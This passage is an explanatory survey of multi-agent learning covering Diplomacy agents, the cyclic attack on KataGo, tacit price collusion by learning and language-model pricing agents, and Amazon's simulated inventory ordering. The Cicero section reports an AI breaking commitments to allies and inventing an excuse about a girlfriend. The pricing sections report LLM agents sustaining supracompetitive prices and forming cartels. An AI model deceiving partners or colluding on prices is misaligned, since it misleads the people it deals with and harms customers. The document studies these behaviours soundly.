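The seven-player results were very different. A single DORA agent among six copies of SearchBot, an older agent built on human games, scored 11%, below the 14.3% expected of an equally strong player. A single SearchBot among six DORA agents scored only 1.1%. DORA had thus learned to play very well among copies of itself. A single DORA agent did even worse among six from a different DORA training run, scoring 7.5% or 3.2% depending on which of the two runs it came from.

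A related agent that started from networks trained on human games scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, so human data helped greatly, but the agent scored only 3.2% against six DORA agents. Its best results depended on stopping training early and never updating the network that proposed orders, because further self-play tends to move an agent away from how humans play.

### piKL: a price for departing from human play

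Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, put a price on such departures. Their method, piKL, starts with a network that imitates people. Let τ(a) be the probability with which this network expects a person to choose action a, and Q(a) the value the agent expects from that action. piKL looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximize

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)].

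The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent chooses each action as often as people do and grows as the frequencies differ more. λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain. The derivative with respect to π(a) must therefore be the same constant c for every action:

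Q(a) − λ log[π(a)/τ(a)] − λ = c.

Solving for π(a), and choosing c so that the probabilities add up to 1, shows that π(a) is proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people hold their position 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and that holding is worth 0 and attacking is worth 1. With λ = 2, the weights are 0.9 for holding and 0.1 × e^0.5, or about 0.165, for attacking, so the agent attacks about 15% of the time. With λ = 0.5 it attacks about 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.1 it nearly always attacks. The agent therefore imitates people when λ is large and mostly follows its own estimate of value when λ is small. An action that people never take has τ(a) = 0, so the agent never takes it, however high its estimated value.

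An action's value also depends on what the other players do. piKL therefore predicts every player's choice with the same formula, recalculates the values against the average of its predictions so far, and repeats both steps many times.

In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues tested agents whose search was penalized for departing from human-like play, with λ setting the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted people's orders about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitating agents. With λ = 0.001, it scored slightly higher than a search without the penalty and still predicted people better. A small penalty thus helped against human-like opponents, but in a two-player zero-sum game it weakens the guarantee, because the strategy is then only an approximate equilibrium, with an error that grows with λ.

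### Diplodocus and the human tournament

The next agent, Diplodocus, used piKL during self-play as well as during games. People differ in how closely they follow common habits, so each simulated player draws its λ from a range of values. Diplodocus accounts for this whole range when it predicts the other players' orders, but chooses its own with a very small λ. The orders it predicts for them therefore stay fairly human, while its own can be stronger.

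Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus and two older methods in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. The players were anonymous and knew that one of them was a program, but not which. To discourage collusion, they were paid by the hour rather than by results.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
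|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with piKL, closer to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with piKL, further from human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Training against a model that imitates people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human games | 13% | 32 |

The ranks use Elo ratings, which account for the strength of opponents and the country each participant played, and cover only participants with at least five games. Nobody who played more than two games had a higher average score than either version of Diplodocus. But each agent played only 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore do not claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The evidence that Diplodocus-High is better than DORA is much firmer, because the 14-point gap between them is almost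 three times its standard error.

BRBot was trained against a model that imitates people, a method similar to the one Carroll and colleagues used in Overcooked. It did much better than DORA, but in a separate test against many other programs it scored 18%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. A likely reason is that the imitation model makes some blunders that real players avoid, and an agent trained against it learns to rely on those blunders.

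Three expert players also reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent was which. One wrote that DORA did not seem to account for vindictiveness and, when playing Turkey, repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another noted that DORA attacked too many players at once and did not consider that they would turn against it. The experts disagreed much more about Diplodocus-Low, which one called exceptional and another very weak, but all three named one of the two Diplodocus versions as the strongest agent.

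### Cicero and negotiation in English

Cicero, Meta's agent for the full game, also had to negotiate. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, which appeared in *Science* in December 2022, combined piKL with a language model trained on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. Cicero goes through four steps:

1. A network trained on human games reads the board and the conversations and estimates what each player will do.
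2. piKL adjusts these estimates towards what would benefit each player, and Cicero plans its own orders in response.
3. The language model writes a message to fit an *intent*. The intent contains Cicero's planned orders and the orders that would suit Cicero best among those the recipient might plausibly give.
4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would lower Cicero's expected score.

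Cicero updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message and plays the latest version at the end of the turn.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Nobody told them before a game that one player was a program, and the only suspicion any player voiced came in a chat after a game. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, which placed it second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. Meta also reported that this was more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%, but that average follows from Cicero's own, because the scores in each game add up to 100% and the six opponents share the remaining 74.2%.

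The league did not show how much Cicero gained from its conversations. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which only three of the seven copies could send messages. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

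They also ran 24 games with people who knew that some of the players were programs. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 games. They would have won about 14 if every seat had had an equal chance. Cicero's planning transferred to human opponents better than its diplomacy did, since its orders were usually better than people's but its messages were less convincing. When a person suggested a move that another person had not planned, the suggestion succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's suggestions to people.

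### Did Cicero deceive its opponents?

The *Science* paper describes Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta AI's web page about the project presents honesty as one of its tactics. Peter Park, a researcher at MIT, told Courthouse News that this seemed suspicious to him, because betraying an ally at the right moment is a large advantage in Diplomacy. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, then examined the game records and found several cases that the original paper had not reported:

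- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England to defend that sea against invaders, and told Germany once England believed it.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to betray it.
- After a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

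Cicero's design suggests how this could happen in a system built to be honest. A message has to match Cicero's plan for the current turn when it is written, but the plan may change a minute later. The intended moves for later turns come from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year doesn't have to reflect anything Cicero has planned. In a test, the filter for messages that contradict the intended moves caught only 65% of them. Another filter removes messages that would hurt Cicero's chances in the game, including honest ones such as a warning that it is about to attack. Cicero's mention of a girlfriend probably came from the training data, in which people explain their absences.

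But a change of plan does not explain every case. Park and colleagues point out that Cicero arranged the attack on England before promising to protect England.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Meta's claim is about how Cicero produces messages, whereas Park and colleagues count as deception any systematic creation of false beliefs for a purpose other than the truth, whether or not the system intends it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also defines deception by its effect and classifies Cicero as deceptive, although its developers aimed for honesty. Meta's researchers did not claim that Cicero was completely open. According to Screenshot Media's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans*, Noam Brown of Meta said that the filters remove the most extreme forms of deception, but that Cicero sometimes leaves out information for strategic reasons.

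To estimate how often Cicero deceived people, Wongkamjan and colleagues used software that compares the moves players promise with the orders they give. It found a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. These figures are rough because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and it misses vague promises such as an offer of alliance. The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1% of other people's.

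Cicero did deceive people, but probably less often than people deceive each other in Diplomacy. By the standards of the game, Meta's description of Cicero as "largely honest" is defensible. Meta's claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, which Park and colleagues quote, is much harder to defend.

In 2024, Meta did not contest the findings about deception. It called Cicero purely a research project, with models trained only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the research in products (Taipei Times, 2024). Cicero itself would be of little use outside the game, but *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that Cicero's method of writing messages to serve a plan and removing those that reveal hostile intentions would work in any exchange of text.

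### Language models as Diplomacy players

Newer work often starts with a general language model instead of building a specialized agent. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets any language model play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. Larger models played best, but smaller ones still played adequately. *DipLLM* (2025) instead fine-tunes a language model for the no-press game. In each test game, it played one power against six copies of another agent. It averaged 23.0% across a group of opponents that included Cicero, well above the 14.3% expected of an equally strong player. However, none of the agents used the equilibrium search that normally strengthens their play.

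Both papers report games among programs, and DORA's case shows that such games can be a poor guide to play with people. But language models learn from human text, so they probably start with more human habits than DORA had. Only games with people would show whether that is enough for alliances to hold.

### The attack on KataGo

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an equilibrium strategy for it would have the full guarantee. KataGo, a freely available program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained other programs, the attackers, solely to beat it. The attackers played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo's network and were rewarded for winning. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, but amateurs can beat them easily, as the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended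 Worlds* (2025) notes. The order of strength among KataGo, the attackers and humans is therefore circular, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The most successful method is the *cyclic attack*. In Go, a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker leads KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would normally see the danger, but KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it and loses every stone in the ring at once.

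The attack still worked when KataGo searched longer, examining up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

### Why the two-player guarantee did not protect KataGo

The guarantee applies to an exact equilibrium, but training finds only an approximation. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much it loses, on average, to the opponent that beats it by the most. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always chooses paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, a net gain of 0.1 wins per game. A player who always chooses rock loses every game to the same opponent.

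Self-play scores do not show this difference. In a balanced zero-sum game, every strategy breaks even against a copy of itself, even always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors. Training finds a weakness only if some copy learns to exploit it. KataGo's copies presumably all misjudged rings, so neither side had a reason to build or attack one, and few training games could have corrected the mistake. More search helps less than one might expect because it still relies on a network that misjudges positions with rings.

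Two-player DORA had a similar weakness, although the best human players lost to it even after unlimited practice. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit DORA, and that opponent won 90.5% of games. Letting DORA search for additional orders during play reduced its opponent's win rate only to 85.8%. Beating every available human is therefore weak evidence that a strategy is close to an equilibrium, since people may never try the moves that would expose its weaknesses.

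### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded with *adversarial training*, which adds positions from the attacks to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained program by training the attackers further. A new cyclic attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, which examined 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this attacker and another new one. But a later attacker that used a larger, oblong ring won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

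These win rates are lower than those against the undefended program, so the extra training probably made attacks harder to find. But it seems to have taught KataGo about particular kinds of rings rather than the danger of rings in general. Newly trained attackers also beat the two other defences tested in the same paper: several rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network.

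Finding such weaknesses now takes less work. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, which can search for situations in which a given agent plays badly without needing a trained attacker. Developers can use such a tool to test an agent before release, but opponents can use it too. Keeping an agent private would make it harder to practise against, but the attack on KataGo also worked on other Go programs, so an opponent may be able to practise on a similar public one.

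## Pricing algorithms: collusion learned in simulation

Unlike Go players, competing shops can both gain at once, by charging their customers more. A cartel does this by agreement, which competition law forbids. In *tacit collusion*, firms keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Pricing programs can learn to collude this way by trial and error in a simulated market. Whether they would do so in a real market depends largely on whether the strategy works against a rival they did not train with.

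### How two programs learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two firms that sell similar products at the same cost. In each period, each firm's program chooses one of 15 prices. Buyers then choose one product or neither, and each program's reward is its firm's profit. The programs cannot communicate and are given no information about demand. Each program's only input when choosing a price is the two prices from the previous period.

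The programs use *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every situation s, here one of the 225 possible pairs of last period's prices, and every price a that it could charge. The number estimates the profit, now and later, from charging a in situation s. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation].

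Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The programs start with random prices and gradually shift to those with the highest entries.

Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by the *profit gain*,

Δ = (π − πₙ)/(πₘ − πₙ),

where π is the average profit per firm, πₙ is the profit in the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and πₘ is the profit if one owner set both prices. Δ is therefore 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Across a wide range of learning settings, the programs reached 0.70 to 0.90. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, Δ was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

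High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a program that learns badly may also charge too much. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and then both gradually raised their prices, usually returning to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the first program lost more from the price war than it had gained from the cut. Programs that gave future profit little weight (δ = 0.35) had a profit gain of only 0.16. Both results suggest that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and had not just overlooked a better price.

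### A game with two prices

A small example shows why such a strategy may depend on the partner. Suppose two shops sell the same product and each charges a high or a low price every day. Each earns 10 if both charge the high price and 6 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it gets all the customers and earns 12, while the other earns nothing. On any single day, a shop earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does, so the competitive profit is 6 each.

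Suppose training produces two programs, A and B. After a day with equal prices, both charge the high price. After a day with different prices, A charges the low price and B copies A's last price. If B undercuts A, the following happens:

| Day | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Low | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | Low | High | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | Low | Low | 6 | 6 |
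| 4 | High | High | 10 | 10 |

B earns 18 in the first three days instead of 30. If A undercuts B, A earns 12 and then 6, instead of 10 and 10. Neither gains from a price cut, so both keep charging the high price.

Suppose a second training run produces a similar pair, and one real shop installs program B from the first run while another installs program B from the second. If their prices ever differ, the shops will swap prices every day from then on, because each program copies the other's last price. Each shop then earns 12 one day and 0 the next, an average of 6, so the profit gain is zero. Training could not have revealed this, because neither program was trained against another that copies. With 15 prices instead of two, programs can punish a cut and return to the high price in many more ways, and separate runs also settle on different high prices.

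### Pairing programs from separate training runs

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran this cross-play test, the same one used in the cooperative games, on Q-learning programs in nearly the same market as Calvano and colleagues'. Here, though, a low score is good for the public. They trained pairs of programs until their strategies stopped changing, which took over 2 million rounds on average. Then they froze the strategies and paired programs from runs that differed only in their random starting point.

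The programs had reached a profit gain of 0.70 to 0.87 with their training partners, depending on the firms' costs. Against new rivals, their profits averaged roughly the competitive level, and playing longer did not raise them. When the new rival also had different costs, the profit gain fell by 72% on average, and the remaining gain went mainly to the lower-cost firm.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown to overfitting. Two pairs that had settled on the same high price responded quite differently to a price cut. When one program from each pair competed in a new market, they could end up in several patterns, none of which was the high price both had charged in training.

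Calvano and colleagues had also paired their programs with new partners, with a milder result. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, but the programs regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The main difference is that their programs kept learning after the swap. Eschenbaum and colleagues' programs also returned to high prices when they could keep learning, but so slowly that the researchers consider it unlikely to be feasible in a real market. Feasibility depends on how often prices change. At one change every five minutes, the 850,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues' programs needed at typical settings would take about eight years, and a tenth of that would take almost ten months. Where prices change that often, a new rival could therefore disrupt high prices only temporarily, provided that demand and the rivals' software stay the same long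 enough for the programs to relearn.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that high prices can survive a change of rival when the programs are limited to simple strategies. They imposed this limit by letting each program see only its own last price, not its rival's. At the higher cost levels, the programs still learned to charge high prices, and they did almost exactly as well with unfamiliar rivals as with their training partners.

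In the two-price game, such a program could charge the high price every day. Two of them would earn 10 each per day, wherever they had trained. But a shop that always charged the low price would earn 12 a day against such a program, which could not detect the undercutting. Without the punishment that makes collusion stable, these high prices probably last only while every seller accepts the same restriction. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms coordinating the design of their algorithms, even if each firm then trains its own.

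### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Most of the changes came around the time the software spread. Because stations that adopt software may also differ from others in ways that affect their profits, the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters, which should depend less on local conditions, to predict adoption by the station.

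Assad, Clark and colleagues found that after fuel stations adopted pricing software, margins rose only at those with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did, according to their 2020 working paper. If the software only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that adoption weakened competition.

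The petrol study is good evidence about the effect of adopting pricing software, but it provides little evidence about what causes that effect and does not show that the programs had learned to collude. A change in a station's pricing does not reveal which software it uses, whether that software learns by trial and error, whether it was trained in a simulator, or whether the station across the road uses the same product. A simple rule that matches every price cut within minutes could also discourage cuts. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites research by Brown and MacKay in which faster pricing technology raised prices for all sellers even when only some of them had it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the petrol study's researchers, write only that adoption "may have softened competition" in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

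### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices from written instructions without being trained in a market, so it has no training partner to overfit to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the last 100 periods and its own notes, and was told to maximize long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, and the agents could not communicate.

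The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, but how far above depended on small differences in the wording of their prompts. A seller could choose either of the following wordings without intending to collude. One prompt ended with a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and agents given it earned close to monopoly profits. With another prompt, which said that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales, the average price was 1.69, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

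Fish and colleagues also tested whether concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. They restarted the runs from earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. Concern about price wars therefore affects prices, but the measured effect is small.

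When one agent had the profitability prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price, though the undercutting agent earned more. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues tested the profitability prompt again with GPT-5.2. Prices were still high, averaging 1.79, and the average profit corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.43.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one difference between sellers at a time. They ran each pairing ten times. Most of the agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model.

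| Two sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Identical agents, told to value future profit | 22% |
| One told to value only immediate profit | 10% |
| One without its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One replaced by a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One replaced by a frozen Q-learning program | 2% |
| One replaced by a smaller language model | 21% |

Prices fell when the agents differed in goals, information or type of algorithm, but a difference in model size had little effect. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues also report that more sellers weaken collusion, with four agents pricing 11% above the competitive level. But the 11% figure uses the competitive price for two sellers. Lee calculates a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers in the same demand model, and the four agents' average price of 1.63 is about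 23% above that.

Lee tested whether models from different companies still keep prices high together. Four sellers used the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. The GPT sellers had no gain because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than same-model markets, but the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive. According to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI* (2026) also found about as much collusion between models from different companies as between copies of one model, among firms that choose quantities instead of prices.

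Gemini opened with the highest prices and tended to make mixed markets more collusive. It earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. Its high prices therefore seem to depend less on punishment than those set by Calvano and colleagues' programs, and they may be less stable against a rival willing to undercut further.

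These results are compatible with those of Keppo and colleagues, whose largest drops came from changing the instructions, the information or the type of algorithm. Lee changed only the model and gave every seller the same instructions and information. Using models from different suppliers may therefore do little to protect customers if the sellers otherwise set up their agents alike. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that even among language models, prices ranged from near-monopoly to competitive, depending on the configuration.

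### Does failed transfer protect customers?

One reassuring reading of the Q-learning experiments is that firms that train their pricing programs separately will probably get programs that cannot collude with each other. Learning to collude in the real market would be slow and expensive, so on this reading there would be no cartel to detect.

But this protection may depend on firms making different choices, and software suppliers can remove those differences. A supplier could train copies of its program against each other and sell them to rival shops, so that each copy would compete with the partner it trained with. Clark and Ershov raise a related concern that a shared supplier could act as the hub of a cartel among its customers. Fish and colleagues note that sellers may also copy the same pricing prompt from a public collection. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which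 makes software for setting rents, targeted the sharing of information between competitors. Keppo and colleagues think their result for missing price data supports the reasoning behind that case.

The second reading is more convincing for language models, because their prices have stayed high through several changes of rival, prompt and model. Some language-model agents also formed explicit price cartels in the simulated Vending-Bench Arena, where they could send each other messages.

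Telling the agents not to collude is probably not enough. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Simulated damages for overcharging brought prices close to that level, and a new competitor entering the market at random pushed them lower still. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain firms' pricing programs and test them in a copy of the market. Such a test would have to include the programs the firm's actual competitors use, because a program that prices competitively against an unfamiliar rival may still collude with a familiar one.

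## Inventory ordering at Amazon: from replayed history to live trials

A shop's rivals can see its prices and respond to them, but neither they nor its customers can see how much stock it has ordered from its supplier. Ordering stock may therefore be one of the few business tasks in which a simulator can leave out other people's reactions. Researchers at Amazon built such a simulator from the company's records, trained ordering agents in it and compared them with the existing system in live trials.

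### The ordering problem

Each week, a retailer chooses how many units of each product to order. If it orders too few, it loses sales, because most customers who find a product out of stock buy it elsewhere. If it orders too many, the surplus ties up money and space. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, describe the problem for one product with three equations:

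Sₜ = Iₜ₋₁ + deliveries that arrive in week t

Iₜ = max(Sₜ − Dₜ, 0)

Rₜ = pₜ × min(Dₜ, Sₜ) − cₜ × aₜ

Here Sₜ is the stock available for sale in week t, Dₜ is demand and Iₜ is the stock left at the end of the week. The retailer orders aₜ units at cₜ each and sells units at pₜ each. An order from week k arrives vₖ weeks later. The reward Rₜ is the week's revenue minus the cost of that week's order, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of rewards over all products and weeks, with later weeks counting slightly less.

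Suppose a kettle sells for 10 and costs 6, deliveries take one week, and the shop starts with 20 kettles. Its records show demand for 15, 12 and 10 kettles in three successive weeks. A policy that orders 5, then 10, then none has these results:

| Week | Stock before sales | Demand | Sales | Stock after sales | Order | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 150 − 30 = 120 |
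| 2 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The total is 260, and two customers leave without a kettle in week 2. To test another policy, the simulator keeps the demand column and recalculates the rest. If the shop orders 7 kettles in week 1 instead of 5, it pays 12 more and earns 20 more the following week, for a total of 268. An eighth kettle would cost 6 and stay on the shelf, lowering the total to 262. The shop's actual orders in those weeks don't affect the calculation.

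Madeka and colleagues also use the equations to speed up training. Their method, *DirectBackprop*, calculates how a small change in each order would have changed the total reward, then adjusts the policy's neural network to increase that reward, instead of relying on trial and error. In the example, it would calculate that each of the first two extra kettles adds 4 to the reward and that the next one subtracts 6.

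### What replay assumes

Replay is valid if the agent's orders have no effect on demand, prices, costs or delivery times. This is plausible for prices, because a large online retailer often matches its competitors' prices and so doesn't choose its own freely.

Under this assumption, every product's history is a fair test of every policy. Madeka and colleagues prove a bound on how far luck can distort the results. Suppose weekly rewards lie within a range of 1, and a developer replays 19 weeks for 80,000 independent products. With 95% probability, the error in average total reward is below about 0.2, out of a possible 19, for a million candidate policies at once, so the optimizer's curse is mild here. Real products are not independent, since holidays and recessions affect many of them together, so the true margin of error is wider. The bound also does not cover errors in the assumption itself.

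The records have gaps that must be filled before anyone can replay them. They show sales, which understate demand whenever a product runs out. Madeka and colleagues estimate the missing demand from page views. If 5% of visitors normally buy a product and 200 people viewed its page while it was out of stock, the researchers add 10 units to that week's recorded sales. Delivery times are also missing for weeks in which the retailer ordered nothing, so the simulator draws them from a forecast.

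### The first live trial

In replayed data from 2019, the DirectBackprop agent earned 79% as much as a hypothetical policy that knows the future, when both started with the stock that a conventional policy would have left. The conventional policy, which orders enough to reach a target stock level calculated from forecasts of demand and delivery time, earned 65% as much as the hypothetical one.

Amazon then randomly assigned 10,000 products to the agent or to its existing ordering system for 26 weeks. Madeka and colleagues report that stock was about 12% lower under the agent, plus or minus 6 percentage points, and that revenue did not measurably change. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2024) reports more measures from the same trial, with stock down 15.2%, order quantities up 31.1%, and no significant change in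 sales or reward. Neither paper explains why the two stock figures differ, but 15.2% is within the first report's margin.

Selling the same amount from less stock is useful because storage costs money. But the reward formula does not include storage costs, and the reward the agent was trained to increase did not measurably rise.

The 31% jump in orders is more surprising. Over half a year, a retailer receives roughly what it sells, plus or minus the change in its stock. Sales held steady and stock fell, so deliveries cannot have risen by anywhere near 31%, and much of the extra quantity probably never arrived. In the simulator, suppliers delivered every order in full, and the agent could order any amount. Madeka and colleagues had acknowledged both simplifications and warned that systematic errors of this kind could make a comparison between two policies meaningless. For example, a policy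 that always buys too much looks wasteful in their simulator but may do well when suppliers deliver less than the retailer ordered.

### Learning how orders arrive

Andaz and colleagues set out to model what happens between an order and its arrival. Suppose the agent orders 100 kettles. The supplier sells them only in cases of 24, so Amazon's software rounds the order up to 120. The supplier has only 75 kettles, and sends 45 the next week and 30 two weeks after that. The old simulator would have delivered all 100 kettles on the same day.

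In their equations, the quantity that arrives j weeks after an order is

min(U, ã) × ρⱼ,

where ã is the order after rounding, U is what the supplier has available, and ρⱼ is the share that arrives in week j. In the example, U is 75 and the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. Amazon rarely knows U, because a supplier that fills an order completely doesn't reveal how much more it had. Andaz and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, *Gen-QOT*, to generate the deliveries directly from the size of the order and information about the product. They used purchase orders for 250,000 products from May 2017 to February 2019 and tested the network on 100,000 orders from the following year. When it gave deliveries a 25% chance of being complete by a certain date, 24% were. It underestimated quantities somewhat. Four weeks after an order, about 11% more had arrived than it predicted.

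Andaz and colleagues compared three policies on a year of past data, still replaying demand and prices but simulating deliveries with Gen-QOT instead of the old rule. With the conventional policy's reward set to 100, the agent trained in the old simulator earned 109.64 and a new agent trained with Gen-QOT earned 117.81. The researchers acknowledge that the new agent's lead is unsurprising, since it was tested in the simulator it trained in. The new agent also ordered larger quantities, especially of products whose suppliers often delivered less than requested.

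Two more randomized trials then tested the new agent against the existing system in Amazon's US store. Each lasted several months and covered thousands of products.

| Change compared with the existing system | First trial (old simulator) | Second trial (Gen-QOT) | Third trial (Gen-QOT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Not significant | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Stock | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Order quantity | +31.1% | −7.2% | Not significant |
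| Sales | Not significant | +3.4% | +1.8% |

These trials are strong evidence that a policy learned in simulation can beat a well-developed conventional system in a real business. The gains in reward were a fifth or less of the 17.8% gain on replayed data, but the products and periods differed, so the difference only roughly measures the sim-to-real gap. No trial ran the two agents side by side, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over the first agent came from Gen-QOT.

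### Checking the simulator on an unfamiliar policy

Gen-QOT learned from orders placed by Amazon's old system. A new agent may order at different times and in different amounts, and the network's forecasts could be wrong for those orders. The third trial produced deliveries under both policies in the same months, so Andaz and colleagues compared the forecast errors for the two groups of products. For the quantity received up to nine weeks after an order, none of the differences was statistically significant. For arrival times, the difference was significant in one of ten probability ranges, which could easily be due to chance.

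The quantity forecasts had become less accurate since the earlier test, but equally so for both groups, so the new policy did not cause the decline. The check was also fairly undemanding, because Andaz and colleagues had picked an agent for this trial that they expected to hold about as much stock as the existing system, and its total orders did not differ significantly either. An agent that ordered 31% more would have tested the network harder.

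The Chinese retailer JD.com has since reported success in a live trial of a different method. In *ORPR*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) first trained a network to imitate orders that a conventional optimization model had calculated from past demand, then improved it by reinforcement learning. JD.com tested it for a month in September 2025 on 331 products, mostly snacks and cakes. Compared with the existing algorithm, holding costs fell by 29.95%, stock sold 5.27 days sooner, and the share of products in stock rose by 2.29%. The test was much shorter and narrower than Amazon's, so the larger effects may not hold across a whole catalogue.

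### The 2026 evaluation

Amazon also needs to know how much stock will arrive at its warehouses in total, so that it can plan staff and unloading space. When a new ordering policy starts, there are no records of what it does. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (October 2026), Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues tested whether simulated records could be used instead. They looked back at two completed deployments of ordering policies, one lasting a year with about 20,000 products and a later one of three months with about 100,000.

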